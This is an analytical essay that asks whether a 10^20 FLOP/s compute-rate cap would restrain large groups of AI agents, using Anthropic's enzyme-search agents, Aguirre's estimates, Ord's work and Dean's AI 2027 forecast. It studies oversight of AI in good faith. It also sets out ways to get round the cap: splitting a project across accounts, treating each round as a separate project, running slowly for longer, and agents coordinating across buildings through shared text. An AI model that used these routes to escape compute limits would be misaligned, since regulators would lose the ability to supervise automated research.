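A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would restrain only very large groups of AI agents. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, about 5 million could write at once before the compute they actually used reached the cap. If the cap applied instead to the peak capacity of their hardware, and the chips achieved 10 per cent of that peak, the limit would be about 500,000 agents. Anthropic used 949 agent sessions to search DNA databases in 2026. If all of them had written at once, at the same speed and on a model of the same size, they would have used less than one five-thousandth of the compute rate allowed by the cap.

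### The worry about many fast copies

A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can get. In 2023 Aguirre argued that this makes the step from expert-level AI to superhuman AI short. Many expert-level systems running in parallel at high speed, and sharing what they learn far more efficiently than people can, would probably amount to a highly superhuman system, even if no single copy were cleverer than a human expert.

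The computation such a group uses is a simple product:

group's FLOP/s = agents × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters

The total compute rate depends on how many agents there are, how fast they work and, roughly, how capable their model is, but not on whether they work together. ChatGPT's million or so simultaneous conversations take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A million agents working on one project with the same model would use just as much, so a regulator who knew only the total could not tell the two apart.

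### Anthropic's search for enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction, according to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports a dispute over the discovery, but the dispute doesn't affect how much computation the work used.

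The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5. They were asked to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents added new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side path, when an agent reading raw DNA noticed an odd repeating pattern. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software misses such anomalies because it looks only for features specified beforehand.

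The search took 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. At 100 billion active parameters, there are two ways to estimate its rate:

- **All sessions writing at once:** 949 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- **Average from the token count:** 2,800 tokens a second × 2 × 10^11 = 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

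The average of 2,800 tokens a second is what only 28 agents would produce if they wrote without a break. It is so much lower than the first figure presumably because many sessions ran at different times or spent much of their time waiting for programs to finish. The first figure is about 1/5,300 of the cap, and the average is about 1/180,000.

The whole search took about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, as much as 430,000 plain chatbot replies. ChatGPT would use that much in about nine seconds if every message got a plain reply.

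It isn't clear which tokens the 215.6 million includes. If it covers only the agents' output, the text they read would add to the computation. Coding agents process about five new input tokens for each output token, which would raise the average to 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the count includes cached text, the true average is lower than 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Mythos 5. With 800 billion active parameters, the highest guess for models of its generation, all 949 sessions writing at once would together use 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 1/660 of the cap.

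This result would hold under any rule for aggregating sessions. All 949 sessions served one project and built on each other's work, so a regulator who counted linked sessions together would include them all, and their combined rate would still be far below 10^20.

### How many agents fit under the cap?

The table varies model size and the speed of each agent. The last column assumes that chips achieve 10 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

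| Active parameters | Tokens per second, each agent | FLOP/s, each agent | FLOP/s, 949 agents | Agents at the cap, achieved rate | Agents at the cap, peak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 100 | 4 × 10^12 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| 100 billion | 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
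| 800 billion | 100 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 630,000 | 63,000 |
| 800 billion | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 63,000 | 6,300 |

The figures for peak capacity at 1,000 tokens a second are probably too high, because chips achieve a smaller share of their peak when they generate tokens faster for each user. All the figures leave out the computation agents use to read. If agents read five new input tokens for each token they write, the 5 million agents in the second row would fall to about 830,000. But agents use almost no computation while they wait for programs or search results, so a group could have many more members than are writing at any one time.

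The number of agents a cap allows falls in proportion to the cap. If each agent runs a model with 100 billion active parameters at 100 tokens a second, a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s allows 500,000 agents, 10^18 allows 50,000 and 10^17 allows 5,000. To stop a group of 949 agents, the cap would have to be just under 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is less than the peak capacity of three servers with eight H100s each.

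If a limit that low applied to a service's total computation, a chatbot with a model of this size could generate replies for at most about 950 people at once. If it applied separately to each set of linked sessions, ordinary conversations would be far below the limit, but the group of agents would not. Whether a cap can spare chatbots and still restrain agents therefore depends more on which computation the regulator counts together than on the size of the limit.

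A limit on linked sessions would be hard to enforce, though. Agents can exchange results through shared files or websites, not just through one company's software, and a user could spread a project over several accounts. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, tracing also stops where a person has significantly changed the input, so a team that rewrote its agents' instructions between rounds could argue that each round was a separate project.

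### Aguirre's estimate of human speed

In 2023 Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 agents working at that speed. But he also put human thought at about 7 tokens a second, and a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to match that. The cap would then allow about 71 million agents.

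Part of the difference comes from a figure that looks a thousand times too high. Aguirre took from a leaked document that GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations per token. At two operations per parameter, that would mean 280 trillion active parameters, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives about a trillion as a typical size for models at GPT-4's level. Someone probably confused billions with trillions, since 560 billion operations would imply a plausible 280 billion active parameters. With that correction, running an agent at human speed takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap allows 25 million agents. The remaining difference between 25 million and 71 million comes from assuming 280 billion active parameters rather than 100 billion.

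The leaked document also indicated that GPT-4 needed about 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips to run at a satisfactory speed. Together these chips have a peak of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but they run a whole copy of the model, which serves many users in a batch. At 10 per cent utilisation and 560 billion operations per token, they could generate 7 tokens a second for about a thousand people, so their combined peak doesn't support the higher estimate.

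The 2025 version of the essay says, based on an Nvidia brochure about Llama 405B, that running an agent at human speed may take as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The cap would allow about 330,000 agents at that rate. Llama 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so generating 7 tokens a second takes only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The brochure's figure may describe the peak capacity of lightly used hardware.

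Aguirre gives a much higher figure for systems that reason at length. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and that competent people solve these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching their speed would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, so a single such system would reach the cap.

This estimate may contain the same error. At 100 billion active parameters, 10^21 FLOP is enough for 5 billion tokens, which is implausible for one puzzle. At 560 trillion operations per token, the estimate corresponds to 2 to 18 million tokens, which is more believable. Correcting the error would lower the compute needed to match human speed on these puzzles to about 10^17 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow about a thousand such systems. That is still far fewer than 5 million, because each system uses much more compute per answer.

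### Fewer agents that think for longer

Ord argues that this kind of heavy inference changes what AI governance has to control. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them with more computation, and the chips used for training could afterwards run "millions" of copies, according to an estimate Ord cites from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei also put current AI at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each copy has 100 billion active parameters and human speed is 7 tokens a second, a million copies running that fast would use between 1.4 × 10^19 and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a range that includes the cap.

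If developers instead improve a model by giving it 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The 5 million agents possible under a rate cap would fall to 50,000. Heavy inference therefore weakens limits on training but makes a rate cap stricter, at least in the number of agents it allows.

However, each of those agents would be more capable. Ord suggests a rough rule that multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its training computation by five. An agent with 100 times the usual inference would then perform like a model trained with 25 times as much computation. The benefit is greatest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

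A developer could also concentrate inference on a few important tasks. Ord gives the example of using 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a task. If all of it ran in parallel, so that the task took no longer than usual, the task would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow 50 such tasks at once. Many techniques stop improving results well before that point, though OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

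A developer willing to wait could avoid the rate cap by running a task at normal speed for longer. With 100,000 times the inference, a task that normally takes 20 seconds would take 23 days, but its rate would never rise above 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The separate limit of 10^27 FLOP would hardly matter, since the task would add only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to the total.

Ord objects more broadly that training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Once a model's abilities depend on how much inference it gets, a regulator has to look at how people use it, which Ord considers more challenging. A rate cap would also require this. The expiring chip licences that Aguirre proposes would reliably meter how much computation was done, but regulators could not tell from them what it was for.

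Developers may also be able to use heavy inference to build a better model. They would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly (a step called distillation), and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. After 40 days of training, its network played at roughly the level of a human professional without searching ahead, and far better than any human when it did search. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it did, each agent would need less inference, and millions of capable agents could again fit under the rate cap. The cap on total computation, which covers distillation, would then have to restrain the process.

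### A forecast of fast research agents

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) estimated the hardware this would take in *Compute Forecast*. In its summary, Dean projects that about a million copies of the AI would work at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of the leading company's computing capacity.

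The hardware part of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts imply 5.5 to 6.7 million by the end of 2026. The forecast of the agents' number and abilities is much more speculative, and Dean says it depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress.

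The quarterly projections for 2027 are somewhat lower than the figures in the summary. The peak and implied rates in the table below are calculated from Dean's figures. The last column shows how many times faster AI research would advance with the agents' help.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Parameters | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits | FLOP/s implied by copies and speed | Research speed-up |
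|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 600,000 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^21 | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 800,000 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 50 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 1 million | 9.9 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2,000 |

The implied rates exceed the hardware's 16-bit peak in every quarter and its 8-bit peak in the first three. Dean calculated the number of copies from the chips' memory speed, which usually limits how fast a model writes, rather than their arithmetic speed. The projected groups are therefore too large or too fast unless the chips do most of their arithmetic at 4 bits and rarely wait for data.

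A cap on peak capacity would restrain these agents in every quarter, since their hardware can run at 4 × 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. A cap on the achieved rate might not restrain them, because at 10 per cent utilisation the hardware would achieve 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in the first quarter and only just approach the cap in the fourth. A limit on single sessions would not restrain them either, because one copy in the fourth quarter runs at about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

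A cap on total capacity would make it difficult to spare the company's customers. Dean expects 13 per cent of the company's computing capacity to serve customers in the fourth quarter, about twice the share that runs the research agents. A regulator who applied the same limit to each use would have to set it at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to avoid restricting service to customers, and the research agents would then be well below the limit.

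The agents account for more compute if the regulator also counts the experiments they run, which take another 35 per cent of capacity in the forecast. Together, the agents and their experiments would use about 6 million H100-equivalents, with a combined peak performance about 60 times the cap. Dean expects a shortage of compute for experiments to increasingly limit research as agents take over the labour. A cap that covered experiments could therefore slow automated research considerably, even if it left many agents running.

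One of the forecast's examples uses hardware whose 16-bit peak happens to be almost exactly at the cap. Dean calculates that this hardware could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The slow group would use 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the fast group 2.7 × 10^19, though the hardware could reach the higher rate only at 4 bits with no idle time. A cap on the achieved rate would prohibit the slow group but allow the fast one, although each fast copy would work nearly 200 times as fast as a person by Aguirre's measure. If the cap is meant to keep AI slow enough for people to supervise, it would prohibit the wrong group.

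### Does total computation track the danger?

Supporters of a cap can answer that it is meant as a backstop. It would rule out extreme concentrations of computation without anyone having to prove that a particular system was dangerous. If it applied to peak capacity, it would rule out the concentration in *AI 2027*. Smaller groups of agents would still face Aguirre's licensing rules, which require a safety case for any system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, however little computation it uses. The agency in charge could also lower the cap as it learned more.

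Aguirre concedes that AI systems below the limits might become superhuman if developers connect enough of them. He expects such a system to be more manageable than a single giant network if developers deliberately build it so that people can understand and monitor it. The meters and permissions behind the cap would also make it easier to impose tighter limits if people decided they needed them. That is a good reason to build the meters and permissions, but a weaker reason to set the cap at 10^20.

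Critics can point out that a group of agents may become more dangerous while using less compute. In Dean's forecast, the computation implied by the agents' number and speed falls by more than half between the second and fourth quarters of 2027, while their effect on the pace of research grows 200-fold, because better algorithms make the model smaller and more capable. This is a projection and not evidence, but the underlying trend is real. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model has fallen by about a factor of four each year, through better algorithms and cheaper chips.

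Lowering the cap would help only if the regulator lowered it quickly enough, and each reduction would also apply to chatbots. A cut from 10^20 to 10^18 FLOP/s would still allow 50,000 agents at 100 tokens a second, more than fifty times as many as Anthropic used. But 10^18 FLOP/s is below the lowest estimate of the compute used for ChatGPT's text. A single limit on a service's total compute would therefore stop today's chatbots from running at their present size long before it restrained a group of agents like Anthropic's.

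Limits on the connections between chips would not stop agents from cooperating either, because they can work together by exchanging text. Five million agents writing 100 tokens a second produce about 2 gigabytes of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token. One 100-gigabit network link could carry six times as much. Restricting fast connections would make it harder to train a large model or run one on many chips, but the agents could run in dozens of separate buildings and still read everything the others wrote.
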